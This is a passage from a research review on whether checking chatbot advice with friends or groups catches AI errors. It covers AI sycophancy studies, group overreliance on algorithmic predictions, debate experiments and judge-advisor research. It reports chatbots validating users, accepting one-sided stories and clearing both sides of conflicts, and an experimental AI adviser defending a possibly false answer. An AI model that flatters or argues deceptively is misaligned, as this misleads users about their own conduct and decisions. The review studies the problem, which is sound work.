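Direct evidence on how often friends side with the person telling the story is hard to find, but there are reasons to expect that they do. Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 people what support they would want when discussing a personal situation, either from someone close to them or from an AI. People wanted much more emotional support (0.77 standard deviations) and validation (0.64) from someone close than from an AI, but about the same amount of practical advice and new perspectives. A friend who senses that someone wants reassurance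 will probably offer it, especially if honesty might damage the friendship.

People who hear only one side of a dispute can still disagree with it. Readers of r/AmITheAsshole see only the writer's account, yet they fault many writers. Unlike a friend, they lose nothing by being blunt. But they can only fault writers whose accounts reveal what they did wrong. If a man who refused to lend his brother money doesn't mention that his brother lent him twice as much last year, the chatbot, his friend and a thousand strangers may all tell him he was right to refuse. Their errors are correlated because they all rely on the same incomplete story.

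His sister, who remembers the earlier loan, could correct it. Someone close to the brother may also side with him and raise more false alarms, but the user would still learn something he had left out.

Suppose a chatbot backs users in 100 quarrels, and 30 of those users were in the wrong. A loyal friend might object to 3 of the 30 bad replies and 2 of the 70 good ones. If the friend approves a reply, the chance that the user was in the wrong falls only from 30% to 28%. Someone who knows both parties might object to 20 of the bad replies and 10 of the good ones, in which case their approval would lower the chance to 14%.

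Sycophancy may also make people less inclined to ask anyone else. Ibrahim and colleagues had 592 people discuss a situation with a sycophantic or neutral AI, then think about raising it with someone they would normally confide in. Those who had used the sycophantic AI felt more strongly, by 0.26 standard deviations, that they had already talked about it enough. They also expected to need more effort to make the other person understand. The effects were small. If the ratings follow bell curves, a random person from the sycophantic group would feel more strongly that they had talked enough than a random person from the neutral group about 57% of the time.

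In a three-week study of 1,364 people, Ibrahim and colleagues compared users of a sycophantic AI with users of a neutral one. The sycophantic AI's users came closer to preferring it over friends and family for personal advice. They didn't spend less time with other people, so they still had chances to ask for a second opinion, but they may have been less interested in one.

### Is the crowd right?

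Reddit users are not moral authorities, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the verdicts may reflect the norms of one community. Their experiments also involved only people in the US. A reader from a culture with stronger duties to parents or siblings might reverse many of the verdicts.

Crowd verdicts also cause a problem specific to peer checks, because the crowd consists largely of laypeople. A study that uses these verdicts can show whether one friend agrees with many strangers, but not whether laypeople in general judge conduct well. If most people share a prejudice, a friend who shares it will appear to be an excellent checker.

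Cheng and colleagues reply that their result holds when they use other judges, such as paid online workers, in place of Reddit. They also tested the models on 6,560 statements about problematic actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. Most people would recognize that forging a signature is wrong without a forum vote. The models endorsed 47% of the statements on average.

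A stronger reply is a test that depends much less on the crowd. Researchers describe the same conflict to a model twice, once from each side, and ask each time whether the person telling the story was in the wrong. In one example, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner. In the other version, the mother asks whether she was wrong to take "a much-needed night" out. If the model tells both that they weren't in the wrong, its answer depends at least partly on who is asking.

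Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, ran this test on 1,000 conflicts. DeepSeek's consumer app cleared both sides in 43% of them, while DeepSeek's model cleared both in 82% when accessed through the interface for software developers. The test is imperfect because the models had to choose between two verdicts, and sometimes neither side has done anything wrong. Retelling a story can also change which facts stand out. But the test shows inconsistency without requiring anyone to decide which party was right.

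A user or friend can run the same test by opening a new chat and telling the story as the other person would. If the chatbot backs both versions, its support for the user is very weak evidence that the user is right. The test requires no expertise, but it does need a fair account of the other side, which a loyal friend may find hard to write.

### Newer models

Klem and Peters tested ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. All four are newer than the models in Cheng and colleagues' studies, but they are not their companies' latest. Klem and Peters looked for four behaviours: validating the user, softening criticism, accepting the user's framing of the situation and absolving both sides of a conflict. The table gives the combined rates.

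| Model | Consumer app | Developer access |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| DeepSeek | 60.5% | 68.3% |
| Gemini | 57.4% | 47.1% |

For three of the four, sycophancy was more common in the app that ordinary people use than through developer access, which is how researchers usually test models. Earlier studies may therefore have understated how much sycophancy users see.

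These rates don't mean that 57% to 82% of the advice was bad. *FIGS* (2026), a rival test of sycophancy, criticises the scoring method that Klem and Peters adapted because it counts warmth as sycophancy. A reply that acknowledges someone's feelings gets a mark against it even if it then tells them plainly that they were wrong. In the *FIGS* experiments, replies written to be as cold as possible passed the older test, but most failed to give the user an appropriate amount of validation.

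Some models show signs of improvement. Klem and Peters cite a study by Kirgis and colleagues in which the average intensity of overt praise and similar sycophancy in the ChatGPT app fell from 1.66 with GPT-4o to 0.78 with GPT-5, on a scale that goes up to 3. In the student project *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, Wang found that DeepSeek R1, which reasons step by step before answering, was less prone to backing both sides of a conflict.

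Less praise doesn't necessarily mean less bias, since Klem and Peters still found that newer models often accepted the user's version of events. Gushing praise can make a friend suspicious, but the bias is probably harder to notice in a calm reply that accepts a one-sided story.

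## Groups of three discussing the same AI recommendation

In most of the experiments so far, people judged AI advice alone, so we could only infer what a friend's opinion would add. A few research teams have shown several laypeople the same AI recommendation and let them discuss it. *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared groups like this with people who decided alone.

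Participants predicted whether real criminal defendants from Florida would reoffend within two years. For each defendant, they saw a short profile, with details such as age, race, current charge and criminal record, and a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial algorithm that several US states have used. The experiment gave no reasons for COMPAS's predictions, so they were probably less persuasive than a chatbot's advice. Bad advice here means a prediction that turned out to be wrong.

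Participants first practised on eight defendants and learned each time what had really happened. COMPAS was right about five of the eight, so they could see that it made mistakes. They then judged six more defendants without feedback. These six came from a pool of 30 for which COMPAS was right 56.7% of the time. Participants earned 40 cents for each correct prediction.

Ninety-three people worked alone, and 233 worked in 92 groups. Group members discussed each case in a text chat until they all chose the same answer. Each group started with three members, but 43 groups lost one and became pairs.

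### Groups followed the algorithm more, right or wrong

| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the algorithm overall | 60% | 73% |
| Followed it when it was wrong (overreliance) | 53% | 68% |
| Rejected it when it was right (underreliance) | 37% | 24% |
| Made the correct prediction | 55.3% | 57.8% |

The differences in the first three rows are statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy is not. Groups rejected good advice less often but accepted bad advice more often, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

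Individuals objected to 47% of the AI's wrong predictions and 37% of its right ones, while groups of three objected to 32% and 24%. If 20% of all advice were bad, 17% of the advice an individual approved would be bad, compared with 18% of the advice a group approved, so a group's approval was no better evidence of good advice than one person's.

The groups' results depend heavily on the algorithm's low accuracy. Someone who always followed COMPAS would have been right 56.7% of the time, about as often as the groups. If groups showed the same extra deference to an AI that was right 80% of the time, they would make about 7 percentage points more correct decisions than individuals, but they would still catch only 32% of the bad advice, a smaller share than individuals would.

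Groups had one clear advantage over individuals, a smaller racial gap in accuracy. Individuals were 14 percentage points less accurate about Black defendants than about white ones, while the gap for groups was 1.8 points.

### How the algorithm settled disagreements

Groups may have deferred more because each discussion opened with an automated message giving the algorithm's prediction. In the chat logs, many groups started by reacting to it, and one group's first comment was "I agree with the machine prediction." A group that starts this way is discussing whether the algorithm is right, which is a narrower question than what the defendant is likely to do. However, individuals also saw the prediction before they had formed an opinion, so this can't fully explain the difference.

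Some groups also used the algorithm as a tiebreaker. In one discussion, one member thought a man charged with stealing a car might reoffend, and another thought he wouldn't. A third wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." The first member then deferred to the others.

This habit of breaking ties in the algorithm's favor could cause much of the extra overreliance, even if nobody in the group trusted the algorithm more than they would have alone. Suppose that group members err independently and are as likely to object as the people who worked alone, that groups of three go with the majority, and that pairs who disagree go with the algorithm. Groups of three would then object to 46% of the wrong predictions and 31% of the right ones, but pairs would object to only 22% and 14%. Averaged over the 49 groups of three and 43 pairs, this gives 35% and 23%, close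 to the 32% and 24% that Chiang and colleagues observed. However, people tend to misjudge the same defendants, which would weaken the effect, so tie-breaking is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

If a user accepts a chatbot's answer, one friend objects, and they let the chatbot break the tie, the friend's objection changes nothing because the tie always goes to the chatbot's own answer.

Groups that overruled the algorithm often seem to have done so because one member felt strongly. In one chat, an undecided member mentioned that the machine predicted reoffending. Another objected that this was only the defendant's second offence and that the first was as a juvenile, and the rest agreed. This may explain the study's main finding about confidence, which is that members of groups that correctly overruled a wrong prediction rated their confidence at 4.09 out of 5, compared with 3.81 for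 individuals who did the same. The difference was only just significant, and other kinds of decision showed no significant difference.

Groups whose members thought differently from each other followed the algorithm less often, but they were no more accurate. Before the main experiment, Chiang and colleagues measured how much a defendant's race and the seriousness of the charge influenced each person's predictions. The 13 groups whose members differed most on this followed the algorithm 60% of the time, compared with 75% for the other 79 groups. Pairs qualified as diverse more easily than groups of three, because only two people had to differ.

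An important limit of this experiment is that the groups had to agree. In an ordinary peer check, a user can hear a friend's objection, remain unsure and ask a pharmacist. The participants were also anonymous strangers with little money at stake. Friends may object more freely than strangers, or less freely if they want to avoid an argument. Participants also couldn't look up the answer or prove it by reasoning, as a friend could when checking an invented court case or a fund's fees. In a pilot study, people who made these predictions without the algorithm were right only 47.5% of the time, so the groups had little knowledge to pool.

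### Facts that only one person knows

Even when members have useful knowledge, they may not share it. Psychologists study this with "hidden profiles", which Stasser and Titus introduced in 1985. In a hidden profile, the facts everyone knows favour one option, but facts that only individual members know show that another is better.

Suppose a chatbot recommends that a retired man lock his savings in a five-year account, and his three children discuss the advice. All three know the same three points in its favour, such as the high interest rate. Each also knows two reasons, unknown to the others, why he may need the money sooner. With three points for the account and two against, each child starts the discussion inclined to approve. Together they know three points for it and six against, but they'll only find this out if they share the reasons the others don't know.

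Groups often fail to pool facts that only some members know. *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?* (Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier research to explain why. Members tend to compare which option they prefer instead of the facts behind their preferences. They mention and repeat shared facts more often than unshared ones, and they give more weight to a fact that someone else can confirm.

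When a group checks a chatbot's answer, everyone has usually seen it, so it gets the extra attention that groups give to shared information. Groups tend to neglect facts that only one member knows, such as a sister's memory that the user once had an ulcer.

Zercher and colleagues tested whether an AI could help small teams choose the best of several candidates for a job as an airline pilot. Of the 81 teams, some had no AI, while others could consult a chatbot based on ChatGPT. Teams chose the right candidate more often than those without AI when the chatbot had all the information spread across the team. When it had only part of that information, they did no better than teams without AI.

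Like a chatbot whose user forgot to mention a symptom, the partly informed chatbot had accurate facts that pointed to the wrong conclusion. It also had some facts that nobody else in the team could confirm, and teams trusted it less. This suggests people can be suspicious of a badly informed AI without making better decisions.

### Pairs who had already made up their minds

An older experiment seems to contradict the finding that groups follow advice more. In *The Cost of Collaboration*, Minson and Mueller (2012) asked people to estimate quantities, alone or in pairs, then let them revise their estimates after seeing other people's. Pairs gave this outside advice less weight than individuals did because they were more confident in their own estimates. They were no better than individuals at judging whether their own estimate or the outside one was more accurate. If pairs had given the advice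 as much weight as individuals did, their final estimates would have been significantly more accurate.

The order of events is probably the main reason for the difference. Minson and Mueller's pairs had already agreed on an answer when the advice arrived, so they had a position to defend. Chiang and colleagues showed everyone the algorithm's prediction before the group had formed a view. The pairs could also revise an estimate slightly towards someone else's, while the groups had to predict whether a defendant would reoffend, so a group that disagreed had to choose yes or no. The advice in the older study also came from people, and a group may treat a machine as more neutral.

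A user and a friend who look at a chatbot's answer together are in a similar position to Chiang and colleagues' groups. Once they agree that the answer looks fine, they may become more like Minson and Mueller's pairs. If a pharmacist then tells them that the starting dose of labetalol is 100 mg, not 500 mg, they may resist the correction more than the user would have alone. Neither experiment tested this sequence, and people would probably trust a pharmacist's correction more than a stranger's estimate.

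### Discussion that raised only confidence

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) analysed 507 laypeople's decisions and measured accuracy and confidence before and after people talked to each other. The study was mainly about debate, a proposed way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In a debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers, and a person decides which is right.

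The questions concerned unfamiliar developments in science and technology. For example, participants had to decide whether the US had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or had funded research into them and then lost interest. They chose an answer, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Some then discussed the question with others and chose a third time. Another group instead questioned a single AI, which argued for one of the two answers whether or not it was true.

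| Procedure | People | Correct answers | Confidence (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single AI adviser | 80 | 51% → 49% | 57 → 73 |
| Debate only | 92 | 41% → 58% | 58 → 68 |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 127 | 52% → 63% → 62% | 56 → 66 → 71 |
| Debate, then discussion with two AIs | 105 | 50% → 54% → 57% | 63 → 71 → 76 |

The debate itself helped. Among people who only read a debate, 19 switched from the wrong answer to the right one and four switched the other way. This group's initial accuracy was below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of its gain may reflect an unlucky start. People who went on to a discussion gained 11 percentage points in accuracy from the debate, but this gain wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests.

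Discussion did not improve accuracy. Participants talked in small groups for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, and they didn't have to agree, unlike those in Chiang and colleagues' groups. Of the 127 participants, 80 (63.0%) had the right answer before the discussion and 79 (62.2%) had it afterwards. Seven switched from right to wrong and six from wrong to right. Participants' average confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1.

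The added confidence seems unwarranted. The scale ran from "not at all" to "extremely" confident, so a score of 71 may not mean a 71% chance of being right, but accuracy should also have risen if talking was as useful as people felt it was. One reason it didn't may be that everyone in a group had read the same debate and few people knew much about the subject, so they had little new to tell each other. A friend with relevant knowledge could add more.

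The single AI adviser raised confidence even more, by about 16 points, without improving accuracy. This procedure is the closest of the four to ordinary chatbot use, though most chatbots aren't instructed to defend a false answer. A user may therefore already be overconfident before discussing the advice with a friend.

Carro and colleagues also sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. The members didn't vote together, but the researchers later counted their answers to find each group's majority. The majorities were right 62.5% of the time, or 65.3% when more confident people's votes counted for more. Individuals in the three experiments that supplied the voters were right about 59% of the time after the debate. Asking several friends separately may therefore be slightly more useful than asking them to talk it over, but the gain is too small to be sure of.

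### Whether the group or the AI goes first

If seeing the AI's answer early is part of the problem, people might do better by discussing the question first. Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2026), in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, tested this with 46 students who solved 19 logic puzzles. They wrote the answers in advance, 13 correct and six wrong, and presented them as an AI's. The first nine were correct so that the students would come to trust the AI.

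Some students worked alone with the AI, and others worked in teams of four. Everyone first answered each puzzle privately. Some teams then discussed the puzzle for a minute, saw the AI's answer, and had another minute to decide. Other teams saw the AI's answer first and then had two minutes for discussion.

| | Before discussion or AI | After discussion | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team discussed first | 50% | 58% | 75% |
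| Team saw the AI first | 58% | – | 79% |

Teams that discussed first were less likely to give up a right answer for the AI's wrong one, but more likely to stick to a wrong answer when the AI was right. This is what we would expect from Minson and Mueller's experiment. The final scores differed by less than one puzzle out of 19. The study had only six teams (the paper's statistics imply seven), too few to show which order is better.

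Students who worked alone ended with 69% of the puzzles right, about the same as the AI's 68%. They were also more likely than the teams to be misled by a wrong AI answer, the opposite of what Chiang and colleagues found. One possible reason is that logic puzzles have demonstrable answers, so a team member who solves one can show the others why the AI is wrong. Another is that every student, unlike Chiang and colleagues' participants, had committed to an answer before seeing the AI's. The private answer may matter more than whether the team discussion or the AI's answer comes next.

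*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) argues for collecting human and AI judgments independently and then combining them, because people often ignore AI advice when it is accurate and rely on it when it isn't. For a peer check, this would mean describing the problem to a friend and asking what they think before showing them the chatbot's answer.

An AI can also help people prepare for a discussion without giving them an answer. In Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, 1,173 Americans discussed disputed policies in groups of three. Some first spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Their discussions scored 0.31 standard deviations higher for quality than those of people who had watched an unrelated video. An AI judge scored the discussions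 on how well people justified their views and how they treated counterarguments. The policy questions had no right answer, so the study can't show whether better discussions also help people detect errors.

### An AI that argues against the AI

A group could also assign someone to disagree. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 in this role, with 350 people in 120 groups of two or three again predicting reoffending. To correct two possible causes of the earlier overreliance, the study had participants make their own prediction before seeing the algorithm's, and it used the majority view as the group's decision instead of forcing a consensus.

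The researchers trained a new algorithm on data that left out Black defendants with few previous crimes, so that it would often be wrong about them. In the experiment, it was right about 37.5% of these defendants and 62.5% of the others.

The devil's advocate had four versions. It argued against either the algorithm or the group's initial majority, and it either asked three critical questions at the start or replied throughout the discussion. A fifth set of groups had no devil's advocate.

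Of the four versions, only the one that kept arguing against the algorithm made groups significantly more accurate. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, or at most about 7 percentage points, and was barely significant (p = 0.047). Even if none of the four versions worked, there was up to a 19% chance of at least one such result. No version significantly reduced how often groups followed the algorithm when it was wrong, which is the main purpose of checking its advice.

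The devil's advocate repeated itself and asked about facts that the profiles didn't contain, and some groups started to ignore or mock it. A newer model would probably argue better. A friend could also play the role, but Chiang and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who argued for a view they didn't hold were less convincing than those who believed it.

Members of the most accurate groups, which had a devil's advocate, rated their own performance lower than participants in any other condition. They also rated the usefulness of their teammates' information 3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.4 in groups without a devil's advocate. Constant argument may have made the discussion unpleasant, or made people more aware of how little they knew. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, people were more confident after a discussion but no more accurate. How reassuring a conversation with friends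 feels is therefore a poor guide to whether it improved the decision.

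## One peer's opinion shown beside the AI's

A user who asks a friend usually makes the final decision alone, unlike the groups predicting reoffending. Psychologists study this kind of decision with the judge-advisor system, an experiment in which one person (the judge) sees someone else's advice before making the final decision.

### How far advice moves people

In the usual version, the judge makes an estimate, sees the adviser's estimate and can then revise their own. Researchers measure how far the judge moves towards the adviser:

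weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a woman guesses that a new boiler will cost £2,000, her friend guesses £3,000, and she settles on £2,300. She has given his advice a weight of 0.3. If they know equally much about boilers and guessed independently, she would do better on average to choose the midpoint, £2,500, because their errors would partly cancel out.

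Most people give their own view too much weight. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, they moved 37% of the way towards the adviser's estimate when the description of the adviser was neutral, 48% when it suggested good advice and 32% when it suggested poor advice. A common explanation is that people know the reasons for their own estimate but not for the adviser's.

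This seems to conflict with the many experiments in which people followed bad AI advice too readily. Part of the explanation may be that judges, like Minson and Mueller's pairs, commit to an answer before they see any advice. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) describes a pension experiment in which people made their own choice before seeing an AI's recommendation. Most moved towards the recommendation but still gave their first choice considerable weight.

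People may also give an AI's opinion more weight than a peer's. Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, had 87 students in Osaka estimate what percentage of each of 30 news articles was written by a human rather than an AI. The students then saw an estimate from either ChatGPT or another student, and could revise their own. They gave ChatGPT's estimates a weight of 0.59 and other students' estimates a weight of 0.33, although both were off by about 28 percentage points on average.

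In 2025, another 133 students gave advice from ChatGPT a weight of 0.51, advice from linguists 0.55 and advice from earlier students 0.32. The linguists' estimates were slightly worse than the students', though the linguists, unlike the students, were not paid for accuracy. The weights seem to have depended more on the adviser's reputation than on the quality of the advice.

Students in the Osaka experiment had to identify AI-written text, not errors. Each student had only one adviser, so the experiment can't show what happens when a peer contradicts a chatbot.

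Other studies find smaller differences between human and AI advisers, or none. In a forecasting experiment described in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people gave a company's AI a weight of 0.65, and a personal AI and a human expert 0.55 each, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped widely. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) re-examined older data and found that people revised their answers similarly whether the advice was labeled human or AI. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), Maier, Wong and colleagues found that people rated chatbot advisers as more trustworthy and convincing than human ones, but made similar donations after talking to either.

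### An AI and a peer on the same screen

Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) came closer to a peer check in *Does More Advice Help?*, showing people an AI's answer and a peer's side by side. In the first of three preregistered experiments, 428 US crowd workers judged whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative. An AI model also judged every review and got 15 right, according to the star ratings the reviewers had given the films. Some participants saw only the AI's verdict, while others also saw a peer's, without any reasons.

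The peers were other crowd workers who had judged the reviews earlier without seeing the AI's verdicts. From a pool of 34, Lu and colleagues chose the three who agreed with the AI most often, three who agreed about half the time, and the three who agreed least. They report how often each group agreed with the AI's correct verdicts and with its incorrect ones, which gives the peers' detection and false alarm rates.

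| Peers' overall agreement with the AI | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Chance that the AI is wrong after an objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | 40% | 18% | 43% |
| 50% | 53% | 49% | 27% |
| 30% | 73% | 69% | 26% |

Peers in the bottom two rows objected often, but nearly as often when the AI was right as when it was wrong. The AI was wrong on 25% of the reviews overall and was only slightly more likely to be wrong when one of these peers objected, so their objections were almost useless for spotting its errors. Each detection rate comes from only 15 judgments (three peers on five reviews), so the exact figures could easily have been different.

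Lu and colleagues chart the participants' results and report the sizes of the differences. The next table gives approximate levels calculated from those differences.

| Peer shown | Overreliance | Underreliance | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 22% | 65% |
| Agrees with the AI 77% of the time | 63% | 28% | 63% |
| Agrees 50% of the time | 60% | 30% | 63% |
| Agrees 30% of the time | 54% | 32% | 63% |

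All three kinds of peer significantly reduced overreliance and significantly increased underreliance, but none significantly changed accuracy. Overreliance fell by about twice as many percentage points as underreliance rose, but the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so people lost slightly more correct answers by rejecting good advice than they gained by rejecting bad advice.

If these effects stayed the same for other AIs, showing a peer's opinion would improve accuracy only when the AI was wrong more than about a third of the time. But accuracy may be the wrong goal, because accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a correct one can do very different amounts of harm. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) makes this argument about community health workers. A worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on her training and colleagues, but one who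 accepts a wrong answer may give a patient the wrong dose. If 20% of an AI's advice is bad, showing the opinion of a peer like those in the 77% group would do more good than harm as long as following a bad answer was more than about twice as harmful as rejecting a good one.

In the second experiment, with 516 people, Lu and colleagues told some participants that the second opinion came from another AI. The second opinion again reduced reliance on the original AI, and its stated source made no significant difference. But the opinions labeled as AI were the same crowd workers' verdicts. A real second AI might make many of the same mistakes as the first, so it could disagree less often when the first was wrong.

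The biggest weakness of these experiments is how little attention people paid. The reviews were 280 to 300 words long and would take most people about a minute to read, but participants averaged about 5 to 8 seconds per decision. Many must have relied on the verdicts instead of reading the review. Someone who read none of the reviews would have done best by following the AI every time, getting 75% right. Even when one of the better peers objected, the AI was more likely to be right than wrong, so such an objection is a good reason to read the review but not to switch to the peer's answer.

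### Better judgment or more doubt

A peer's objection could help people identify the AI's mistakes, or it could just make them doubt everything the AI tells them. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses a definition of appropriate reliance that requires the first, because people must be able to tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference.

Lu and colleagues' participants responded to a peer's objection in much the same way whether or not the AI was right. When the AI's verdict was correct, people who saw a peer object had 61% to 70% lower odds of following it than people who saw no peer's opinion, depending on the group of peers. When the verdict was incorrect, the odds were 62% to 75% lower. Participants also reacted about as strongly to peers whose objections were nearly worthless as to better peers. They had no feedback on who was right, so they had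 little chance to learn which peers to trust.

Surprisingly, a peer's agreement didn't make people more likely to follow the AI. When the AI was wrong and the peer agreed with it, participants followed it less often than those who saw no peer's opinion. Seeing the peer contradict the AI on other reviews may have made them more doubtful in general.

This slightly eases the worry about false comfort, but it may not apply to someone who asks a friend about a single answer. Participants judged 20 reviews in a row and saw plenty of disagreement, while that person may see only the friend's approval. Seeing a peer's opinion also made no detectable difference to participants' confidence when they were wrong. When they were right, participants shown the peers who agreed with the AI least were more confident than those shown no peer.

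General doubt can still catch some errors. A person who stops trusting the AI has to rely on their own judgment, and the 34 crowd workers who judged the reviews without AI were right 64% of the time. That may be why overreliance fell more than underreliance rose, even when the peer's objections carried almost no information. But the benefit was small. About 24% of the AI verdicts that participants accepted were wrong when they saw no peer's opinion, compared with 21% to 23% when they saw one.

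### Asking only when in doubt

People might benefit more from a peer's opinion if they asked for it only when they suspected a mistake. In the third experiment, 336 people judged the same reviews, and those outside the control group could click a button to see a peer's verdict. Only 34% to 39% of them, depending on the group, ever clicked it.

People who used the button were not much better than chance at choosing when to ask. Those with access to the peers who agreed with the AI most asked for a peer's opinion on 51% of its wrong verdicts and 47% of its right ones. For those with access to the peers who agreed least, the figures were 43% and 37%. Across both groups, about 27% of the verdicts they asked about were wrong, compared with 25% of all verdicts.

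Lu and colleagues compared each person who asked a peer at least once with someone similar in the control group. Among the 31 people who asked peers who usually agreed with the AI, overreliance was 47%, compared with 61% for their matches. Underreliance was not significantly higher, and the reported figures imply that it was about 20% in both groups. Accuracy was not significantly different, at 73% compared with 69%. Asking the peers who agreed least also reduced overreliance, but it increased underreliance. In an earlier version of the paper, Lu, Wang and Yin (2023) report that people who asked these peers had an accuracy of 68%, compared with 70% for their matches.

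The result for the 31 people is the best evidence in these experiments that a peer can improve judgment without making people more doubtful in general. But it is fragile because people chose whether to ask, and those who did had less education and less programming knowledge than those who didn't. Matching can account only for differences the researchers measured.

Among everyone who had the button, underreliance was higher than in the control group and overreliance was not significantly lower, which is also hard to reconcile with this success. If asking the better peers didn't increase underreliance, most of the increase must have come from people who never saw a peer's opinion. The button itself may have made them suspicious of the AI, or the groups may have differed by chance. If chance can explain the increase, it might also explain part of the improvement among the 31 who asked.

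### A friend who has already seen the answer

All the peers in these experiments gave opinions that were independent of the AI's. A friend who is shown a chatbot's answer can't do that, and is more like the participants who saw the AI's verdict but no peer's opinion. Those participants objected to about 25% of the AI's wrong verdicts and 22% of its right ones.

Even the three peers who most often agreed with the AI objected to 40% of its wrong verdicts and only 18% of its right ones. Comparing them with participants who saw the AI's verdict first is rough, since the peers were a small, selected group, but it suggests that seeing the verdict first makes people worse at catching the AI's mistakes. If a friend judged as those participants did, his approval would lower the chance that the AI was wrong only from 25% to 24%.

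The user can avoid this by asking for the friend's opinion before showing him the AI's answer. That works for a film review, which the friend can read himself, but for a drug dose, an independent guess from someone who knows nothing about the drug isn't much help either.

The peers were also anonymous strangers. Lu and colleagues point out that people may respond differently to someone they know and trust. A friend's objection might persuade them more than a stranger's, whether or not the friend is a better judge. A friend can also explain his reasons, which these peers could not.

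### When one adviser breaks ranks

Some users, including some of the Reddit users with legal problems, ask several chatbots the same question. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, studied how people respond when several AIs agree and when one dissents. In the main study, 260 people in Japan each made 50 predictions from profiles about a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. They recorded their own answer, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, and answered again. Each AI gave a short explanation and was right 70% of the time.

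Advice from three AIs helped people more than advice from one on two of the three tasks. On the income task, average accuracy was 73.7% with three AIs and 70.6% with one. On the dating task, median accuracy was 68% with three and 64% with one. Five AIs were not significantly better than one on any task. When the five split three to two, people's answers were no more accurate after the advice than before it.

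The next table shows what people did when they had initially disagreed with the majority of a three-AI panel.

| Task | Kept a right answer when the majority was wrong: unanimous panel | Same, with one dissenter | Switched to a right answer when the majority was right: unanimous panel | Same, with one dissenter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
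| Second date | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

Most people gave up a right answer for the AIs' wrong one when the panel was unanimous, but most kept it when there was one dissenter. With a dissenter, they also kept their own wrong answers more often when the majority was right. When people initially disagreed with the majority, their final accuracy was 47% to 51% with a dissenter and 53% to 57% without one, and only the difference on the income task was significant. So the dissenter made people more independent but no better at telling when the majority was wrong.

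This comparison isn't entirely fair to the dissenter, because the unanimous and divided panels were judging different cases. AIs tend to agree on easier cases, so following a unanimous panel is often sensible. The AIs had also learned from the same data, so their agreement was weaker evidence than the same agreement among independent advisers.

In panels of five, a lone dissenter made people less likely to switch to the majority's answer. On the reoffending task, they switched in 38% of cases where they had initially disagreed, compared with 67% when the panel was unanimous. On the dating task, the figures were 42% and 65%. The decrease on the income task was not significant.

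All these dissenters were AIs. When a friend disagrees with one chatbot, the advice is evenly split rather than one against a majority, and the user may side with the chatbot, as some of the groups of three did. If the user has already chosen an answer, having someone agree with it may matter more than whether the advisers agree with each other. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams answering questions with help from AIs. When a team had a wrong answer and one AI confirmed it, the team failed to adopt correct AI advice 64.5% of the time. A friend who confirms a user's wrong answer might have a similar effect, but this experiment didn't test that.

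Tsuchiya and Baba also measured confidence, on a scale from 0 to 6. After advice from three unanimous AIs, confidence rose by 0.4 to 0.5 points. When one of the three dissented, confidence fell by about 0.2 points, and when one of five dissented, it didn't change significantly. A friend's objection might likewise stop a user from becoming too sure of a chatbot's answer, even if the friend can't tell whether the answer is right.

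## Reasoning puzzles: when discussion exposes a wrong answer

Unlike the crowd workers who judged film reviews, a friend can explain why an answer is wrong, and for some questions a good explanation is enough to show which answer is right. The case for checking with peers is strongest for these questions, which psychologists have mostly studied using puzzles.

### The four-card puzzle

The psychologist Peter Wason devised the best-known example in the 1960s. Four cards lie on a table, showing A, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other.

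The right answer is A and 7, but a common answer is A and 4, the two cards that match the rule's wording. An odd number behind the A would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7, which people miss. Turning over the 4 is pointless because the rule doesn't say that even numbers must have vowels behind them.

Nobody needs outside knowledge to see this. Someone only has to ask, "What if there's an A behind the 7?"

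Only 10% to 20% of people solve this task alone, but when Moshman and Geil (1998) had people discuss it in small groups, 70% to 80% solved it. *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014) reports both figures.

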